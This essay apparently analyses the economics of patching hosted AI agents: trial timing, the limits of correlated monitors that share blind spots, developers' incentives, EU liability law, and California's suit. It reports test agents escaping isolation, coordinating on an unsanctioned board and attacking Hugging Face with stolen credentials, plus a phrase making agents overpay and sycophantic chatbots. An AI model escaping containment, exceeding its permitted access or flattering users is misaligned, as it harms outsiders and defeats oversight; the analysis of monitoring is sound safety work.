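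If the exploit were more serious, costing $5 a day per copy, waiting two more days would cost $9.9 million, and the developer should release the patch at once. The developer should also skip the trial if it would miss most faults. Suppose it reveals only a quarter of them, perhaps because the developer measures whether restaurants like the new version and not what they spend. The expected loss is then $2.51 million, more than with no trial.

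For a small trial that lasts as long as it would take to notice the fault after a full release, the trial pays if

q × c × h > g

where q is the chance that the patch is faulty, c is the share of faults that the trial catches, h is the daily harm to each copy from a faulty patch, and g is still the daily loss per copy to the exploit. In this example the trial has to catch about half of all faults to justify the delay.

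A larger trial can sometimes be shorter. If a fault affects one copy in 10,000 each day, a one-day trial of 20,000 copies is as likely to reveal it as a two-day trial of 10,000. Halving the trial's length would reduce the total expected loss from $1.01 million to about $510,000. But some faults take time to appear, however many copies are in the trial. OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback for GPT-4o and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

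The developer can also separate the urgent repair from the risky one. It could release a simple filter after an hour's trial, then test the retrained model for two weeks. The long trial would do little harm as long as the filter worked in the meantime.

### Monitors that share a blind spot

A developer could have copies of its agent watch each other for faults, as Locasto and colleagues proposed for web servers, and also have them test the next version. Nagaraj and Lee prove a limit on what this can achieve if the monitors make the same mistakes.

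Suppose N monitors each estimate how far an agent's behavior has shifted, and the developer averages their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/N]

If the errors are independent, r is zero and ten monitors reduce the variance to a tenth. If r is 0.3, ten monitors reduce it only to 37%, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 30%. A million such copies would reduce the variance only slightly more than three independent monitors would.

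This also limits how fast the developer can detect a fault. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the average delay is

delay = Δ/2 + Δ × ln(1/α)/I

where Δ is the time between checks, α is the rate of false alarms that the developer accepts, and I is the information from one check, which is inversely proportional to the variance. Suppose the monitors check once a day, α is 0.001, and one monitor provides 0.23 units of information per check. That monitor takes about 30 days to detect the fault. Ten independent monitors take three and a half days, but ten with a correlation of 0.3 take nearly 12, and adding more never reduces the delay below about nine and a half. Stricter standards of proof also take longer. Accepting only one false alarm in a million would double the 30 days to about 60.

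The theorem assumes that errors are correlated but doesn't estimate the correlation, r, for real models. A developer can estimate it by planting faults and recording which ones each monitor misses. If two monitors each miss 20% of the faults and their errors are independent, both should miss the same fault 4% of the time. If both miss it 15% of the time, the correlation between their misses is about 0.69, and the second monitor adds little. Monitors from different companies should do better than copies of one model. But prompt injections often work on several companies' models, so these monitors probably miss some of the same faults.

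Shared errors slow detection, but a fault can go entirely undetected if no monitor measures what has changed. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors count its destructive operations but don't record their targets. If the agent stops deleting scratch files and starts deleting the main code at the same rate, adding more monitors of this kind won't reveal the change. Monitors that check only whether each fruit swap was fairly priced would likewise miss that the swaps form a circle.

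Copies of the fruit buyer are especially poor judges of the fault the developer wants to repair. A copy with the same circular preferences will probably approve each swap when it reviews another copy's trades, and it may approve a patch that leaves those preferences in place. A simple program would find the loss by adding up the fees and comparing each restaurant's stock before and after the trades.

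Related models can still help once someone knows what to look for. OpenAI used Codex to compare training outputs with and without goblins, which exposed the reward that favored them. But users had already complained about the model's overfamiliar manner, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins had asked the investigators to include them. User feedback may be most useful as a source of questions rather than as a reward. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims in its title that users notice things language models miss.

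Averaging votes on a patch can hide this kind of warning. If 99 copies approve the patch and one professional fruit buyer objects, approval is still 99%. But the copies' votes may amount to only two or three independent opinions, so the developer should find out what the buyer saw before releasing the patch.

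## Finding whose losses lead the developer to issue a fix

A developer that can repair a million copies of an agent overnight may still leave an exploit alone if others bear the losses. Predicting whether it will issue a fix requires knowing who bears the losses, who can see them, and who can make the developer pay for them. The developer's share of the losses, s in the payoff model, depends largely on these facts. The losses include those of outsiders as well as those of the agents' owners. The developer's *incentive process* consists of the payments, penalties, user ratings and legal duties that determine which faults it repairs.

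### Bank fraud and the burden of proof

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) traces many security failures to incentives instead of technology. Its main example is cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

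Anderson concludes that we should expect problems wherever the party able to protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails. Banks in a few countries are a small sample, and they probably differed in other ways too, but the mechanism is simple and applies to hosted agents. The developer keeps the records, as the banks did, and a restaurant that thinks its agent overpaid would need them to find out what the agent was offered and why it accepted. Anderson and Moore write that British banks generally got away with claiming that their systems were secure, so any customer who complained must be wrong. A developer could similarly reply that the agent had followed the restaurant's instructions.

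The restaurant's loss is harder to notice than the bank customer's. The customer sees a withdrawal he didn't make, while the restaurant gets an order it wanted at a slightly inflated price.

Developers have even less reason to issue a fix when the losses fall on outsiders. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer, but would hardly pay $1 to stop someone from using it with many other hijacked computers to flood Amazon's website with traffic. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the traffic came from, since they could press their users to install protection or supply it themselves. This should work better for hosted agents than it would have for home computers, because the developer already runs every copy and has no users to persuade.

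### The same loss with three values of s

Suppose again that a million fruit buyers each lose $0.50 a day, and that a patch costs $2 million, takes three days and prevents 362 days of losses, or $181 million. The developer gains from issuing the patch if s is above about 1.1%. The following three flaws all cause losses of this size.

Outsiders discover that they can get free computing by putting their own programming work in fake offers to the fruit buyer. Each copy wastes $0.50 of computing time a day. If restaurants pay a flat monthly fee, the developer bears the whole loss, so s is 1. It will probably issue the patch as soon as someone reads its computing bill. But if the developer charges restaurants for their agents' computing time, the restaurants pay for the waste and the developer earns its usual margin on it. A change in the price plan can therefore remove the developer's motive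 to fix the flaw without any change to the agent.

Next, merchants discover a phrase that makes the copies accept prices five cents too high. At ten orders a day, each restaurant loses $182.50 a year. If one restaurant in 200 notices and gets a full refund, s is 0.5%. The patch would then save the developer $905,000, which is less than it costs, so the million restaurants go on losing a total of $500,000 a day. But if 1% of the restaurants would otherwise leave, and each brings the developer $300 a year in profit, the patch saves another $3 million, which is enough to make it worth issuing to all of them.

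Now suppose that merchants pay the developer a 10% commission on everything the agents buy. Each nickel of overpayment brings the developer half a cent, or $18.1 million over the 362 days. After refunds of $905,000, the developer earns about $17.2 million from the flaw, and s is −9.5%. The developer would lose money by issuing the patch even if it were free. Refunds, penalties and lost customers would have to reach about 11.1% of the losses before the patch paid for itself.

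| Flaw | Who loses | Who can see it | Who can make the developer pay | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted computing time, flat fee | The developer | The developer, on its own bill | Nobody needs to | 100% |
| Overpaying merchants | Restaurants | The developer, if it compares prices; a few careful restaurants | Restaurants that demand refunds or leave | 0.5% from refunds, about 2.2% if 1% also leave |
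| Overpaying merchants, with a commission | Restaurants | The same, but the developer sees higher revenue | Courts and regulators, if they find out | −9.5% |

The developer may never treat the flaw in the last row as a fault. If it tests several versions and releases the one that brings in the most revenue, it will tend to choose one that overpays, even if nobody there decided to cheat the restaurants. User ratings can have the same effect, as when users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. An alarm for falling revenue or ratings can't detect a flaw that raises both. The developer needs to measure how well the users did, for example by comparing the price the agent paid with the lowest price available that day, and it should probably give that measure to people whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

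### Releasing early because patches are cheap

Central patching also affects how many faults an agent has when it is released. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modeled a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in patching it. A carmaker has to repair every faulty car, but a software company can write one patch and supply it to each additional customer for almost nothing. A larger market spreads the fixed cost of the patch over more customers, so the company has a reason to release a product with more faults, sell it widely and repair it later. Early release and investment in patching reinforce each other, because a company that is good at patching can enter the market sooner.

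Suppose that removing a fault before release would cost the developer $5 million, mostly in sales lost during the delay. Repairing it after release would cost $2 million plus the developer's share, s, of the losses incurred before the patch. If the patch takes 30 days, losses across a million copies come to $15 million. Delaying the release would therefore be cheaper overall, at $5 million instead of $17 million. But if s is 10%, repairing the fault later costs the developer only $3.5 million ($2 million plus $1.5 million), so it releases the agent with the fault.

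If the patch takes only three days, the losses are $1.5 million and early release costs $3.5 million in all, which makes it the better choice even for a developer that bears every loss. So a developer that releases agents early and patches them quickly isn't necessarily neglecting its users, who also get the product sooner. Arora and colleagues find that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The danger is that the developer never issues the promised patch. In this example, it has no reason to issue one after the release if s is below 1.1%, and the losses then continue all year.

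The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) compares software with physical goods at similar costs. The software monopolist releases a product with more bugs but invests more in support after the sale. Both findings probably apply to hosted agents, whose patches cost even less to distribute.

A later model, *Patching the Cloud* (2015), is closer to the case of hosted agents. It compares a vendor that runs its software for its customers with one whose customers run it themselves. The hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects, yet its most profitable strategy is to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them. It also makes a larger profit than the other vendor.

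This is a problem for anyone hoping to get more repairs just by raising s. The payoff model treats the release date and the number of faults as fixed, but a real developer chooses them together with its spending on patches. But more defects don't always mean that the vendor has done too little. In the same model, the hosting vendor may leave fewer defects after patching than is socially efficient, because some defects cost more to remove than the harm they cause.

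### What happens to a reported flaw

When a flaw harms only users, the developer often learns of it from someone else's report. It then has to decide whether to act on the report, and s affects that decision too. Atlassian repaired one of the two flaws reported in its assistant Rovo, while the other still worked after 74 days. Neither report involved a known attack on a customer, so Atlassian made at least one repair without waiting for losses. The other flaw may have been harder to repair, so the delay alone doesn't show that Atlassian lacked a motive.

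Developers also have more reports than they can handle. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug in that time. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds far more, but has probably missed the attacker's bug. Anderson puts the defender's chance of finding it within a year at 10%, although his figures give 1%, which strengthens his point. After ten years, he adds, the attacker would have found nine more bugs, and the defender would have sent Microsoft so many reports that the company would have stopped reading them.

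If a developer with too many reports ranks them by its own expected losses, the report about free computing will go to the top and the one about five-cent overpayments near the bottom. The developer can also put its own losses first before anyone files a report. Many software companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws and set rules for which flaws qualify. If the rules cover break-ins and leaked data but not bad purchases, a researcher who discovers the merchants' phrase gets no reward, and the developer can reject the report as out of scope without disputing that restaurants are losing money.

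To judge a particular developer, you would want the date of each report and repair, the reason for each rejection, and an estimate of who was losing money and how much. An average repair time could hide a difference between how the developer treats its own losses and other people's. It might take two days to repair flaws that cost it money, reject most reports of other flaws, and still report an average of two days, because rejected reports have no repair date.

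### What European law will add

From next week, EU law will make developers pay for some of the harm their agents cause. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9 to bring their national laws into line. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, though it may be hard to say when a heavily retrained agent becomes a new product.

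The directive counts software as a product and has no exception in its definition for software that runs on the manufacturer's servers. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. For a developer that can patch every copy, the important provisions concern control:

- A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer is able to supply updates, even if it doesn't supply any.
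- A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this defense if the defect comes from a faulty update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is within its control.
- A manufacturer can also plead that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect. But the relevant knowledge includes what became available during the period of control, and a hosted agent never leaves the developer's control. Member states may also abolish this defense for some products.

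Central patching therefore increases a developer's legal responsibility. The developer can't exclude this liability by contract, or reduce it on the grounds that a third party, such as a dishonest trader, also contributed to the harm. Issuing a better version doesn't in itself make the old one defective, so the developer needn't fear that every patch will be treated as an admission of a defect.

The directive also deals with part of the problem British bank customers had. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer doesn't comply, the court will presume the product was defective.

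The restaurants can't claim under the directive, which covers only natural persons, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes, with slightly different wording for each. A household that paid five cents too much couldn't claim either. So s stays the same for the merchants' exploit unless national law offers another claim. The directive could raise s a great deal if a household version of the agent ordered peanuts for someone with an allergy, or if a flattering chatbot made a user's illness worse.

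#### Duties to repair and report

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires repairs whether or not anyone claims damages. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities effectively throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are likely to use the product for less time. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available.

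The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, according to the final provisions on Prighter's site. The Wikipedia article *Cyber Resilience Act* gives December 11, 2027 as the date the act in general applies.

The act covers only some hosted agents, because it applies to products with digital elements and any remote processing by the manufacturer that a product needs to work. It would probably cover an app on a restaurant's tablet and the developer's servers that the app relies on, but probably not an agent that restaurants use only through a website. A separate directive on network security applies to larger cloud providers. A prompt injection that makes an agent leak data looks like a vulnerability under the act, but a tendency to accept high prices may not count as one.

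The act also affects customers who stay on an old version. A manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version is allowed to fix vulnerabilities in only the latest version, as long as users of earlier versions can switch for free and without paying extra to adapt their systems. A restaurant chain that would have to rewrite its ordering software to switch could argue that the developer still has to patch the old version.

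A duty like this works differently from liability, because the penalty for ignoring it needn't depend on the size of the losses. If F is the penalty that a developer expects for leaving a flaw unpatched, the patch pays if

s·N·g·(H − T) + F > C_p

For the fleet of 50,000 copies in the earlier example, a patch would have saved the developer $905,000 but cost $2 million, so the exploit ran all year. An expected penalty of about $1.1 million would be enough to make the patch worth issuing. Fixed penalties are therefore most useful for smaller fleets, whose losses are too small to justify a patch even when the developer bears a fair share of them.

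The two laws can also work together. Prighter's *Recital 31*, taken from the Cyber Resilience Act, explains that a manufacturer could be liable, regardless of fault, for damage caused by a product that is unsafe because it lacks security updates.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental agents when they escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown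 vulnerability.

This case matters because the victim was an outsider with no subscription to cancel. No customer was using the agents, and no trader was exploiting them. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them in experiments. If so, patching every customer's copy would not have patched these agents.

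In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The court has not decided any of this.

Much of the dispute is about who can see the losses. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers'. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Both statements could be true, so a developer's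 own account of the harm may not be enough.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside researchers to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. But METR says that OpenAI later shared a broader set of records, and that these greatly strengthened its report. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by several states for more transparency.

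California is asking for several remedies, which would affect OpenAI's incentives differently. Restitution would raise s directly by returning money to those who lost it. Surrendering profits would matter most for a flaw that earns the developer money, such as the overpayments on which it earns a commission. Court orders could change how OpenAI tests its agents, regardless of the losses.

The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so their effect depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled users once against each defendant, the total would be $5 billion.

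States are also trying to raise s for flaws that users may like. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its Attorney General alleges that the company put speed to market and profit ahead of users' safety. Boone counts at least eight states with suits over ChatGPT. The suits contend that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while harming vulnerable people. If they succeed, a developer will have a financial reason to treat excessive agreeableness as a fault even when it improves the ratings.

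### Could reputation and large customers be enough?

Developers may fix flaws that lose their users money, even without a legal duty to, because they want to keep their customers. This is more plausible when a customer is large. A chain of 10,000 restaurants would lose $1.8 million a year to the merchants' phrase, so it could afford to hire someone to compare prices. At $300 of profit per restaurant, the chain is worth $3 million a year to the developer, which is more than the patch costs. If the chain threatens to leave, the developer has reason to issue the patch. Because patching is central, the patch would also protect the other 990,000 restaurants, including those that never noticed the problem.

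This protection fails if the developer can satisfy the chain more cheaply, for example with a refund or a private filter, and leave everyone else's copies unchanged. The developer with a 10% commission has a particularly strong reason to do that.

Competition may also help. When Arora and colleagues model two competing companies, the one that offers customers more value releases earlier and with more bugs, but also invests more in patching. For competition to help, though, customers have to recognize good support. Anderson explains why they might not, using the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Half the cars on a market are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer $2,000, so the owners of good cars won't sell, and soon only bad cars are left, selling for $1,000. Similarly, restaurants that can't tell a careful developer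 from a careless one won't pay extra for care.

Independent tests could solve this, but Anderson warns against letting the seller choose and pay the tester. Software vendors who paid for their own security evaluations had a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. The difficulty of switching agents weakens competition further. A restaurant that has connected its accounts and suppliers to one agent may put up with small losses rather than start again with another.

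There is some evidence so far that concern for reputation leads developers to issue fixes. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, more than a year before Florida sued, even though users had liked it in the trial. But users could easily see that fault and complain about it in public, unlike an overpayment of five cents. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret because it came in September 2026, the same month California announced its investigation of OpenAI. Concern for customers and fear of regulators could both have contributed.

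Better evidence would come from comparing flaws that cause equal losses and are equally hard to repair, but differ in who bears the losses. If concern for reputation is enough to motivate repairs, developers should repair flaws that harm users about as quickly as flaws that waste their own computing time. The comparison should measure repair time from the day of the first report, because developers notice their own losses sooner.

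The new directive allows another test. If legal liability matters, developers should get faster at fixing flaws that can injure people, but not flaws that only make them overpay. Comparing Europe with America would be less informative, because a central update prompted by a European claim would probably protect American users too.

If a developer found a flaw that was increasing its revenue and fixed it before any customer, journalist or regulator knew, that would be the most convincing evidence that developers issue fixes to protect their reputation. Outsiders would rarely hear of such a fix, but the developer could publish when it found and patched the flaw and how much commission it gave up.
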